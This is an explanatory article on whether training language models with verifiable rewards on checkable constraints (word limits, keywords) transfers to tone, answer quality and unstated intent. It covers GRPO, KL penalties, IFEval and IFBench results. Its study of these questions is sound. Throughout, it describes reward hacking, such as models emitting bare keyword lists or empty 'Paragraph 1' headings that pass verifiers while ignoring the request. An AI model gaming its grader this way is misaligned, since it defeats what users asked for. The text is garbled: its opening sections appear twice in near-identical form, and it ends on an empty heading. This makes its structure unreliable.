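# Does training on checkable constraints teach language models to follow uncheckable intent?

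## What can be checked, what cannot, and how transfer is measured

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks, in the way the user asks for it. Developers improve it partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Human graders are slow and expensive, and language models used as graders make mistakes, so developers have turned to instructions that a short program can check, such as word limits, required keywords and output formats. Such a program can't check most of what users want from a response, and it is an open question whether training on the checkable instructions also makes a model better at following the rest.

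Suppose a parent types: "My daughter is six and gets her jab tomorrow. Explain how vaccines work so I can read it to her. Use at most 100 words, include the word 'practice', and keep the tone reassuring." *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a prompt into a request (the task itself, here explaining how vaccines work) and constraints (conditions the response must also meet). *Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a constraint hard if it can be checked with strict rules, like the word limit and the keyword here, and soft if it needs interpretation, like the reassuring tone.

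The parent also wants things the prompt never mentions. A six-year-old has to be able to follow the explanation by ear, so bullet points are no use, and a list of rare side effects could frighten the child at bedtime. Intent here means everything the user wants from the response, whether or not the user said it.

A verifier is a program that returns pass or fail for a response. For the vaccine prompt, it takes a few lines of code to count the words and search for "practice". Grading models this way goes back to *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark IFEval. The benchmark avoids instructions like "write with a funny tone", because nobody can say exactly what counts as success. Even checkable instructions can be graded wrongly. If the user asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model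 puts that line in bold, a plain text match fails it. IFEval therefore adds a loose score, which strips out formatting marks and the first or last line before checking again. However, the loose score can pass a response that should fail, such as one that is over its word limit until a line is removed.

A bigger gap is that the program checks only the word count and the keyword. "Practice makes perfect" passes because it is three words long and contains the keyword. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of IFEval in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, noting that incoherent text can pass if it avoids commas and the letter "c".

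### How a check becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's result as the training reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open model, which kept the objective of earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function. The method is called IF-RLVR when it rewards following hard constraints. Most of the experiments on instruction following run it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

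In one step of GRPO on the vaccine prompt, the model (also called the "policy") writes several responses, say four. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to each response that meets both hard constraints and 0 to the others. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update.

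| Response | Verifier | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation, 92 words, has "practice" | 1 | +1 |
| "Practice makes perfect." | 1 | +1 |
| Best explanation of the four, 118 words, has "practice" | 0 | −1 |
| Good explanation, 95 words, lacks "practice" | 0 | −1 |

The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are whole numbers. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets that response's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first two responses and lowers it in the other two, within a clipping range that removes the incentive to move far in one update. The three-word stub gets the same advantage as the clear explanation, and the best explanation of the four becomes less likely.

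If only one of the four responses had passed, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each failure's about −0.58, so a success counts for more when successes are rare. If all four had passed or all four had failed, there would have been no difference to learn from. Group size therefore matters, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

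The last ingredient is a leash. Training keeps a frozen copy of the base policy, the model as it stood before this round of reinforcement learning, and charges a penalty when the new policy's probabilities drift away from the copy's. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and the full objective in *Tulu 3* is

reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

where β sets how much drift costs. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss and estimates it token by token as r − log r − 1, where r is the base policy's probability for the token divided by the new policy's. If the two agree, r is 1 and the penalty is zero. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, r is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19.

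The size of the penalty depends on β, which varies widely between papers. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, so the penalty for doubling a token's probability is under 0.008. Yoon and colleagues used 0.001, a fortieth of that. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) set β to zero for models with no earlier instruction training, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, drops the term. The penalty is therefore weak or absent in many recent runs.

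*DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer correct more often but did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct. The suggested interpretation is that training promoted correct answers the model could already produce, without adding much fundamental ability. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) found similar room for improvement in instruction following before any such training. Two models were far more likely to succeed on an IFEval prompt at least once in 64 attempts than in a single attempt. If RLVR mostly promotes responses the model could already produce, it matters a lot which of the passing responses it promotes.

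### Five kinds of transfer

Transfer means improvement on something that training did not reward. It helps to sort it by distance from the trained rules, nearest first.

1. New values of a trained rule. Pyatkin and colleagues trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, and tested on limits of 1 to 20.
2. New kinds of hard constraint. A model that has practised word limits and keywords now has to write two statements for every question.
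3. Soft constraints. The parent asked for a reassuring tone, and no reward ever depended on tone.
4. Quality of the answer to the request. The child should come away knowing roughly what a vaccine does.
5. Unstated intent. The text works when read aloud to a nervous six-year-old.

A program can grade new values and new kinds of hard constraint. Grading soft constraints and anything beyond them takes judgement, usually from another language model (an LLM judge). This makes measurements less reliable for the more interesting kinds of transfer.

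Answer quality needs its own place on the list because a response can meet every stated constraint, soft ones included, and still fail the request. Transfer to answer quality can also be negative, because meeting a constraint can conflict with giving a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice, which makes it hard to write a usable recipe. They observed that models just trained with IF-RLVR tend to prioritise the constraint, while many other models prioritise the recipe.

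Mehta and colleagues illustrate unstated intent with a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A list of beginner's vocabulary would fit the wording of the request but be useless to this user. Obeying the wording of an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose is called literal compliance.

### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons not to

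The argument for transfer is that following instructions is one general skill. On this view, a model that exceeds a 100-word limit can usually write short texts, but it stopped applying the limit partway through. Training that corrects this should also help when the instruction it stops applying is about tone. Zeng and colleagues argue for something like this, saying that exact rewards give a model a "transferable meta-skill" that goes beyond the particular rules.

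Mehta and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis to explain a surprising result. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 single-turn prompts, each containing many requirements, and some of the largest gains came in long conversations, which the training data did not contain. On one test of whether a model retains instructions across turns, the pass rate rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. They suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether the requirements arrive together or accumulate over a conversation. I would not treat this as strong evidence about hard constraints.

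## What can be checked, what cannot, and how transfer is measured

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks, in the way the user asks. Developers improve it partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Human graders are slow and expensive, and language models make mistakes when they grade, so developers have turned to instructions that a short program can check, such as word limits, required keywords and output formats. Most of what users want from a response can't be checked this way. It is an open question whether training a model on checkable instructions also makes it better at following the instructions a program can't check.

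Suppose a parent types: "My daughter is six and gets her jab tomorrow. Explain how vaccines work so I can read it to her. Use at most 100 words, include the word 'practice', and keep the tone reassuring." *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a prompt into a request, the task itself (explaining how vaccines work), and constraints, conditions the response must also meet. *Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a constraint hard if strict rules can check it and soft if it needs interpretation. In this prompt, the word limit and the keyword are hard constraints, and the reassuring tone is a soft one.

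The parent also wants things that aren't in the prompt. A six-year-old has to be able to follow the explanation by ear, so bullet points don't help, and a list of rare side effects could frighten the child at bedtime. Intent is everything the user wants from the response, including what the user never said.

A verifier is a program that returns pass or fail for a response. For the vaccine prompt, it is a few lines of code that count the words and search for "practice". This way of grading models goes back to Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), who introduced the benchmark IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They wanted to avoid instructions like "write with a funny tone", where the standard for success is unclear. But a verifier can still misgrade a response to a checkable instruction. If the user asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the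 model puts that line in bold, a plain text match fails the response. So they added a loose score, which strips out formatting marks and the first or last line before checking again. The loose score can wrongly pass a response that is over its word limit, because removing a line can bring it under the limit.

A bigger gap is what the program doesn't check. "Practice makes perfect" passes because it is three words long and contains the keyword. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of IFEval, that nonsense can pass if it avoids commas and the letter "c".

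### How a check becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's result as the training reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open model. The report kept the objective of earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function. When RLVR rewards obeying hard constraints, it is called IF-RLVR. Most experiments on instruction following run it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

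In one step of GRPO on the vaccine prompt, the model, or "policy", writes several responses, say four. The verifier gives 1 to each response that meets both hard constraints and 0 to the others. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update.

| Response | Verifier | Advantage |
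|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation, 92 words, has "practice" | 1 | +1 |
| "Practice makes perfect." | 1 | +1 |
| Best explanation of the four, 118 words, has "practice" | 0 | −1 |
| Good explanation, 95 words, lacks "practice" | 0 | −1 |

The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1 for the passing responses and −1 for the failures. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets that response's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing responses and lowers it in the two failures, with clipping to remove the incentive for large changes in a single update. The three-word stub gets the same advantage as the clear explanation, while the best explanation of the four becomes less likely.

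If only one of the four responses had passed, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each failure's about −0.58, so rare successes count for more. If all four had passed, or none had, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them. Group size therefore matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than related algorithms because it calculates a response's advantage entirely by comparison with the others in its group. The *DeepSeekMath* runs used 64 samples per prompt.

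The last ingredient is a leash. Training keeps a frozen copy of the base policy, the model as it stood before this round of reinforcement learning, and charges a penalty when the new policy's probabilities drift away from the copy's. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and the full objective in *Tulu 3* is

reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

where β sets how much drift costs. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss and estimates it token by token as r − log r − 1, where r is the base policy's probability for the token divided by the new policy's. If the two agree, r is 1 and the penalty is zero. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, r is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19.

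The size of that penalty depends on β, and some recent runs use little or no penalty. With the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty for a token whose probability has doubled is just under 0.008. Yoon and colleagues used a β of 0.001, a fortieth of that value. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, set β to zero for models with no earlier instruction training, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, drops the penalty term altogether.

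In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer right more often but did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. Training seemed to promote correct answers that the model could already produce, without adding much fundamental ability. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) found similar room for improvement in instruction following. Two models were far more likely to succeed at an IFEval prompt at least once in 64 attempts than in a single attempt. If RLVR mostly changes how often a model gives responses it could already produce, it matters a lot which of the passing responses the training promotes.

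### Five kinds of transfer

Transfer means improvement on something that training did not reward. It helps to sort it by distance from the trained rules, nearest first.

1. New values of a trained rule. Pyatkin and colleagues trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, and tested on limits of 1 to 20.
2. New kinds of hard constraint. A model that has practised word limits and keywords now has to write two statements for every question.
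3. Soft constraints. The parent asked for a reassuring tone, and no reward ever depended on tone.
4. Quality of the answer to the request. The child should come away knowing roughly what a vaccine does.
5. Unstated intent. The text works when a parent reads it aloud to a nervous six-year-old.

A program can grade transfer to new values and new kinds of hard constraint. From soft constraints onwards, grading takes judgement, which in practice usually comes from another language model, an LLM judge. The measurements are therefore less reliable for the more interesting kinds of transfer.

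Answer quality should be listed separately because a response can meet every stated constraint, including the soft ones, and still fail the request. Transfer to answer quality can also be negative, because a model trained on constraints may favour them when they conflict with quality. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice, which makes it hard to write a usable recipe. They observed that models just trained with IF-RLVR tend to favour the constraint, while many others favour the recipe.

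Mehta and colleagues illustrate unstated intent with a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A list of beginner's vocabulary fits the wording of the request but is useless to this user. Providing one would be literal compliance, which means obeying the wording of an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose.

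### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons not to

The argument for transfer is that following instructions is one general skill. A model that exceeds a 100-word limit can usually write short texts, but the limit stopped having much influence partway through the response. On this view, training that corrects this lapse should also help when the model neglects an instruction about tone. Zeng and colleagues similarly argue that exact rewards give a model a "transferable meta-skill" that goes beyond the particular rules.

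Mehta and colleagues similarly suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether the requirements arrive together or build up over a conversation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 single prompts dense with requirements. Surprisingly, the largest gains on outside tests came in multi-turn conversations, which the training data did not contain. On a test of whether a model retains instructions across turns, the pass rate rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. The hypothesis may be right, but these results are weak evidence for learning from hard constraints alone, because the reward came from an LLM judge applying criteria that experts had written with users' intent in mind, and the figures come from a single training run.

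Researchers have also looked for the skill inside the model. *MulDimIF* (2025) traces the gains from training on constraints mainly to the attention modules, which weigh earlier text as the model writes, and describes the result as greater sensitivity to constraints. Zeng and colleagues found that a model trained only on hard constraints put less weight on the constraint text and more on the request. It is not obvious how both findings could describe the same skill.

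The sceptical argument starts from what the reward leaves out, and Yoon and colleagues set it out with Bayes' rule. Write x for the request, c for the constraints and y for a response. The best response is the one with the highest probability given both x and c, and

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so only the two factors in the numerator matter. The factor p(c | y, x) is high when the response meets the constraints, and the verifier approximates it reasonably well. The factor p(y | x) is high when the response is a likely reply to the request taken alone, and nothing in the verifier's reward corresponds to it. For a question about vaccines, the response "Practice makes perfect" scores high on the first factor and very low on the second. Likelihood is only a rough proxy for quality, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because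 any policy whose responses all pass earns the maximum reward, even if it writes only stubs. That would be reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted it to measure.

In theory, the KL penalty closes part of this gap. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the exact solution of the *Tulu 3* objective multiplies the base policy's probability of each passing response by the same factor, e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities. Passing responses therefore keep their relative proportions. If the base policy wrote twenty passing responses with real explanations for every passing stub, the trained policy would too.

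On this idealised account, transfer depends on what the base policy's passing responses were already like. If responses that meet a word limit also tend to get the tone right, making them more likely also improves tone. If decent answers can rarely meet the constraint, as with the tiramisu recipe, favouring responses that pass makes bad answers more likely. Real training falls short of the ideal. When β is at or near zero, very little keeps the passing responses in the base policy's proportions, so a model can end up producing whatever passes most reliably.

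One result consistent with the sceptical view comes from *MDP-GRPO* (2026), where RLVR raised compliance with format, punctuation and length constraints close to the ceiling but did little for constraints that depend on semantic knowledge, such as those on language. The paper suggests that verifiable rewards correct lapses in compliance but do not add knowledge. The result is weaker evidence against transfer to tone, since a model that can already sound reassuring does not need new knowledge to do so.

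### The benchmarks and their judges

Two of the standard benchmarks contain only hard constraints. IFEval has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench because most models had overfitted to IFEval's short list. It has 300 prompts that attach 58 new types of constraint to real user requests. Both benchmarks report constraint satisfaction, the share of prompts on which the response passes the verifiers, so they can measure transfer only to new kinds of hard constraint.

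Four others mix hard and soft items:

- FollowBench, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, takes a plain instruction and adds constraints one at a time, up to five, on matters such as content, style and format. Programs grade the closed-ended items and an LLM judge the open-ended ones. Its "hard satisfaction rate" is the share of responses that meet every constraint, and has nothing to do with hard constraints in the sense used here.
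- CFBench, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CFBench*, has 1,000 Chinese instructions in ten categories of constraint, and GPT-4o grades each response against a checklist. One of its scores ranks requirements by priority: a response must meet all the primary ones and more than 60% of the secondary ones.
- ComplexBench, by Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, has 1,150 instructions whose constraints can form sequences or depend on conditions. It grades helpfulness separately, meaning whether the response completes the basic task regardless of the other constraints, and so comes closest of the four to isolating answer quality.
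- AdvancedIF, by He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, has 1,645 prompts, many of them long conversations or system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model). Experts wrote a rubric for each, a list of criteria that an LLM judge grades separately.

Benchmarks cover unstated intent least well. He et al. deliberately avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions. Mehta et al.'s 75-prompt benchmark covers unstated intent better, since its 1,559 criteria include implicit ones.

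A higher score on a mixed benchmark does not establish transfer to soft constraints, because the hard constraints may account for the whole gain. The breakdown by constraint type matters more than the total. All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies small changes. If a prompt has 20 independent criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, it passes the whole prompt 36% of the time. If it meets each one 97% of the time, it passes 54% of the time.

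*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists systematic faults in LLM judges, including sensitivity to prompt wording and answer order. Wen and colleagues found that LLM judges are poor at counting and keyword checks, which is why ComplexBench uses programs for those items. Zeng and colleagues found that the judges often miss violations. In *MCJudgeBench* (2026), good overall scores could hide large differences in how reliably a judge handled individual constraints.

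Some judge errors come from how the criteria are worded. When Mehta and colleagues asked a judge whether a poem avoided alliteration, it flagged "his heart", so they had to spell out what poetic alliteration is. They now test each criterion before using it. Whoever wrote the criterion grades a response by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. They consider this more important for training than for evaluation, because reinforcement learning efficiently finds and exploits a judge's errors.

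## From trained rules to new rules

The oldest evidence covers the two nearest kinds of transfer, to new values of a trained rule and to new kinds of hard constraint. The earliest comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that introduced verifiable rewards for instruction following and reported small gains.

They trained their models from Meta's Llama 3.1 in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate good responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned from pairs of responses to favour the better one. The last stage was RLVR. They made 14,973 instruction-following prompts for it by taking random requests from an older training set and adding constraints from IFEval's list of 25. They mixed these with a similar number of maths problems and gave the model 10 points for a correct response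 and none for an incorrect one. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a second model rather than from a group of samples.

RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model's IFEval score from 81.1% to 82.4%, or about seven more prompts out of 541. On IFEval-OOD, a test Lambert and colleagues wrote with 52 constraints that aren't on IFEval's list, the score rose from 23.9% to 24.3%. Even these gains may not have come from the constraint reward. For the 405B model, the team dropped the constraint prompts, which hadn't helped much in early runs, and used only maths problems for RLVR. The IFEval score still rose from 85.0% to 86.0%.

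The results from their supervised stage are more telling. Part of the training data was synthetic, including examples written to satisfy IFEval's constraints. Without the synthetic data, the 8B model's IFEval score fell from 72.8% to 53.6%, but its score on IFEval-OOD, which tests new constraints, barely changed (17.6% with the data, 18.0% without). Lambert and colleagues suspected that models with high IFEval scores had mostly overfitted to its constraints.

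They also reported early cases of a model attending to the constraint and ignoring the request. With a weak KL penalty (β of 0.01), some responses had no meaningful content. It also happened in one of the samples they presented as the healthy comparison, from a run with a β of 0.1. The task was to give the length of a pen in five paragraphs with a divider between them. The model wrote "Paragraph 1" through "Paragraph 5" and nothing about the pen.

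### New rules for testing and training

Pyatkin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Tülu 3, then studied what makes a model generalise to new rules. The 58 constraints in their test, IFBench, fall into seven categories, including counting, formatting and copying. A few are things a user might plausibly want, such as dates in a particular format. Many are closer to puzzles, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, using only words whose lengths are prime numbers, or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The user requests come from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and people checked that each request made sense with its constraint.

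They wrote another 29 constraints for training, called IFTrain, meant to cover the building blocks of such rules. Adding IFEval's 25 gave 54 kinds of training constraint.

Some of the "unseen" test rules in IFBench closely resemble the training rules in IFTrain. One IFTrain rule requires a palindrome, while an IFBench rule requires ten. Another IFTrain rule requires the model to repeat the request unchanged, and the IFBench version requires it to change the first word. One rule, which requires a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, is on both lists. A better IFBench score after this training is still evidence of transfer to new kinds of hard constraint.

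To make a training prompt, the team took a request from the Tülu 3 data and attached between one and six constraints, using a table of conflicts to avoid contradictions. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts. They trained with GRPO, drawing 16 responses per prompt, and a run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs. The reward for a response to a prompt with n constraints was

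reward = Σ (pass_i × multiplier_i × weight_i), summed over i = 1 to n

where pass_i comes from the verifier for constraint i, and the other two terms set how much that constraint counts.

Because the reward is a sum, it gives partial credit, so the model can improve on prompts that it never gets entirely right. Suppose a prompt has five constraints worth one point each, and four sampled responses meet 4, 3, 3 and 2 of them. An all-or-nothing reward would give every response zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group. With the sum, the average reward is 3 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

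This may help explain why training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results on both IFEval and IFBench than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Training on many rules at once seems to help models follow one or two.

### The main result

The team compared the 8B Tülu model after its DPO stage (Tülu-DPO) with the same model after IF-RLVR. They also included a Qwen2.5-7B model that went from pretraining to IF-RLVR without SFT or DPO.

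| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-DPO 8B | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| Tülu-DPO 8B after IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base after IF-RLVR | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 | 15.3 | 59.4 | 26.0 |

(In their introduction, Pyatkin and colleagues give slightly higher IFBench scores, 45.9 and 54.7, for what appear to be the same two trained models.)

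Tülu-DPO gained 19.1 points on IFBench, while the original Tülu 3 run gained 0.4 on IFEval-OOD. So training does transfer to new kinds of hard constraint, given enough of it on a varied enough set of rules. But the transfer was incomplete, since the trained model still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts.

For the same model, the gain was largest on rules about words, where scores rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Scores rose from 13.3% to 36.7% on rules about sentences, from 35.2% to 64.3% on format rules, and only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting rules. Several of the word rules closely resemble rules in IFTrain, and the rule that appears on both lists is a word rule, so I would attribute part of the 41-point gain to familiarity. The word rules also had the most room to improve.

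Training on checkable constraints made Tülu-DPO worse on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares responses to ordinary user requests with GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusting for length. Its win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, a drop of more than a third. Pyatkin and colleagues call the harm slight, which fits the small changes in school maths (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and reasoning (BBH) but seems to understate the drop on AlpacaEval 2. The much gentler RLVR in Tülu 3 had raised the same score slightly, from 33.5% to 34.5%.

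The Qwen model is an extreme case. It beat the trained Tülu model on IFBench by nine points but won only about 1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. The team attributes its poor results elsewhere to the missing stages of training, which is reasonable because nobody had trained it to be a helpful assistant. Still, it shows that a model can be good at following new verifiable rules and almost useless at answering people.

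### What carries over and what doesn't

The team also varied one part of the training at a time. These experiments used different runs, so their scores may not be directly comparable with each other.

One experiment tested whether training on a rule carries over to new values of it. Many constraints contain a number, such as a maximum number of sentences. For training, the team drew that number from the range used in the test, from a wider range that included the test's, or from a range that didn't overlap with it. On IFEval, training on the separate range consistently gave the lowest scores. The wider range, which takes no extra effort to use, did about as well as the test's own range and often better. Some of what the model learned must have been tied to particular numbers, perhaps the typical length of a 30-sentence response, because the choice of range shouldn't have mattered much if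 the model had simply learned to count sentences and stop at the limit.

Another experiment left a whole category of IFEval constraints out of training. Leaving out the length rules or the keyword rules hurt the IFEval score most. Leaving out the rules on upper and lower case or on format barely mattered, and the model still reached 89.65%. The format result is weak evidence that skill with other rules carried over, because Tülu-DPO already met 94.2% of format constraints before any IF-RLVR. Length, one of the two categories whose removal hurt most, had the lowest starting score of the four, at 68.6%. The result for case rules is better evidence of transfer, since they started at 82.9%. But the overall score also depends on how many prompts test each category, so a small category could get worse without changing the total much.

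The team trained on all 29 IFTrain constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. As expected, IFEval scores were highest when training included all 25. IFBench scores depended much less on how many IFEval constraints the model was trained on. If rule-following were one general skill, the 20 extra kinds of rule should have helped with new rules too. Perhaps 29 was already enough variety, or perhaps IFEval's rules are too simple to teach much that helps on IFBench.

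The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered more for trained rules than for new ones. To compare them, the team collected responses from five models and kept the 31,751 prompts for which they could pair a response that met every constraint with a response that broke at least one. They then trained with each algorithm on those prompts.

| Starting model | Algorithm | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
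| Tülu after SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| Tülu after SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| Tülu after DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| Tülu after DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

When training started from Tülu-DPO, GRPO was 10 points ahead on IFEval but only 1.3 points ahead on IFBench. Most of its advantage was on rules the model had been trained on.

The last row also shows how much the details of a run matter. That run used the same starting model and algorithm as the main result but scored 30.6 on IFBench instead of 44.6, a larger difference than any between DPO and GRPO in the table. A likely reason is that this experiment needed prompts on which at least one model had met every constraint, and such prompts tend to be easy. Of the fully correct responses, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and only 2% to prompts with five. If so, much of the gain in the main result came from hard prompts with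 many constraints.

The team also compared starting points. Training directly from the base model, without the earlier stages, gave slightly lower scores on the familiar rules in IFEval but scores 8 to 10 points higher on the new rules in IFBench. Tülu-DPO, which descends from the Llama 3.1 base model, scored 92.2 on IFEval and 44.6 on IFBench after IF-RLVR, while Llama 3.1 trained directly from the base scored 88.2 and 54.1. For Qwen2.5, the scores were 89.1 and 45.9 from the instruction-tuned model and 87.8 and 53.7 from the base.

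Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning. They had the base models think for up to 10,240 tokens before answering, while the instruction-tuned models used their usual chat format. Thinking could plausibly help with a rule like "use only words of prime length", because the model can draft and check. But the base models also had no KL penalty and no behavior from earlier instruction tuning to unlearn, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

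In the multi-turn version of IFBench, the model is given a request and an answer to it, then told in a new message to rewrite the answer so that it obeys a constraint. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B trained only on single prompts scored 71.7 on this version, slightly better than the same model trained on multi-turn examples (68.6). Learning to follow a rule inside a request seems to carry over well to following one that arrives later, at least when the rule is checkable.

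### Obeying the rule at the expense of the answer

The clearest example of what went wrong is a maths problem about a flower shop. The shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and each 1-yuan price cut adds 25 sales a day. The user asks which cut maximises profit, and also wants at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords including "shoulder", and at least six highlighted sections. The model's response was just the keywords in bold, repeated: call, implement, physical, shoulder, interview, interview, call, implement, and so on.

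The solution takes a few lines (cut the price by 19.60 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan), and the constraints allow it. A response could solve the problem, explain it at tedious length and include the odd keywords. But the verifiers would score that response no higher than the list, which is much easier to produce.

To see whether this was a wider problem, the team had GPT-4.1 rate responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts from 1 to 10, judging each against the prompt with its constraints removed. On both benchmarks, GPT-4.1 rated the model's responses from before IF-RLVR higher. Yoon and colleagues later found the same pattern of better compliance and lower quality in three pairs of OLMo 3 models.

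The judge's preference is weaker evidence than it looks. A summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will read badly to a judge who doesn't know about the rule, so a model that obeys more such rules would get lower ratings even if it wrote the best possible response under them. The fall on AlpacaEval is harder to explain this way, because those requests don't come with IFBench's odd constraints. The model's ordinary answers had also got worse in some way.

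### Adding a reward for the answer

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by bringing in a reward model, a model trained on human or AI preferences to score how good a response is. If V is the reward from the verifiers and S is the reward model's score, the final reward F is

- V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V, if V ≤ 0

They chose 7 because it was about this reward model's average score. A response gains nothing by scoring far above 7, which should limit the incentive to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

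Suppose that, of the four vaccine responses from the previous section, the reward model gives the clear explanation a high score and the stub, "Practice makes perfect," a low one. The clear explanation now gets a total reward of 2 and the stub 0.5, while the two failures still get 0. The advantages become about +1.68 for the clear explanation, −0.15 for the stub and −0.76 for each failure, so training now makes the stub slightly less likely instead of more likely. The best explanation of the four, which ran over the word limit, still gets no credit for its quality.

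After 1,100 steps with this reward, Tülu-DPO scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. It recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 AlpacaEval points that the verifier-only model in the main result had lost. But it kept only 5.0 of that model's 11.1-point gain on IFEval and 4.5 of its 19.1-point gain on IFBench, so most of the reduction was in transfer to new rules, which IFBench measures.

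One possible reason is the formula, which gives a response 1.5 points more for a high score from the reward model than for a low one. If each constraint is worth one point, a high-scoring response that meets four of five constraints gets 5 points, while a low-scoring response that meets all five gets 4.5. When the model can't both meet every constraint and score highly, it gets more reward by breaking a constraint. A smaller bonus might have kept more of the gain in compliance, and the team calls for more work on how to combine the rewards.

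The reward may be only partly responsible for the low score. The run drew 8 responses per prompt rather than 16 and stopped at 1,100 steps. Its IFBench score is also close to the 30.6 from the verifier-only GRPO run in the comparison with DPO. Measuring how much the reward model lowers the score would require two runs that differ only in the reward. Lambert and colleagues had earlier advised against adding a reward model's scores to verifiable rewards because the results were noisier, but they tested this on maths, where a correct answer is most of what the user wants.

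### IFBench in late 2026

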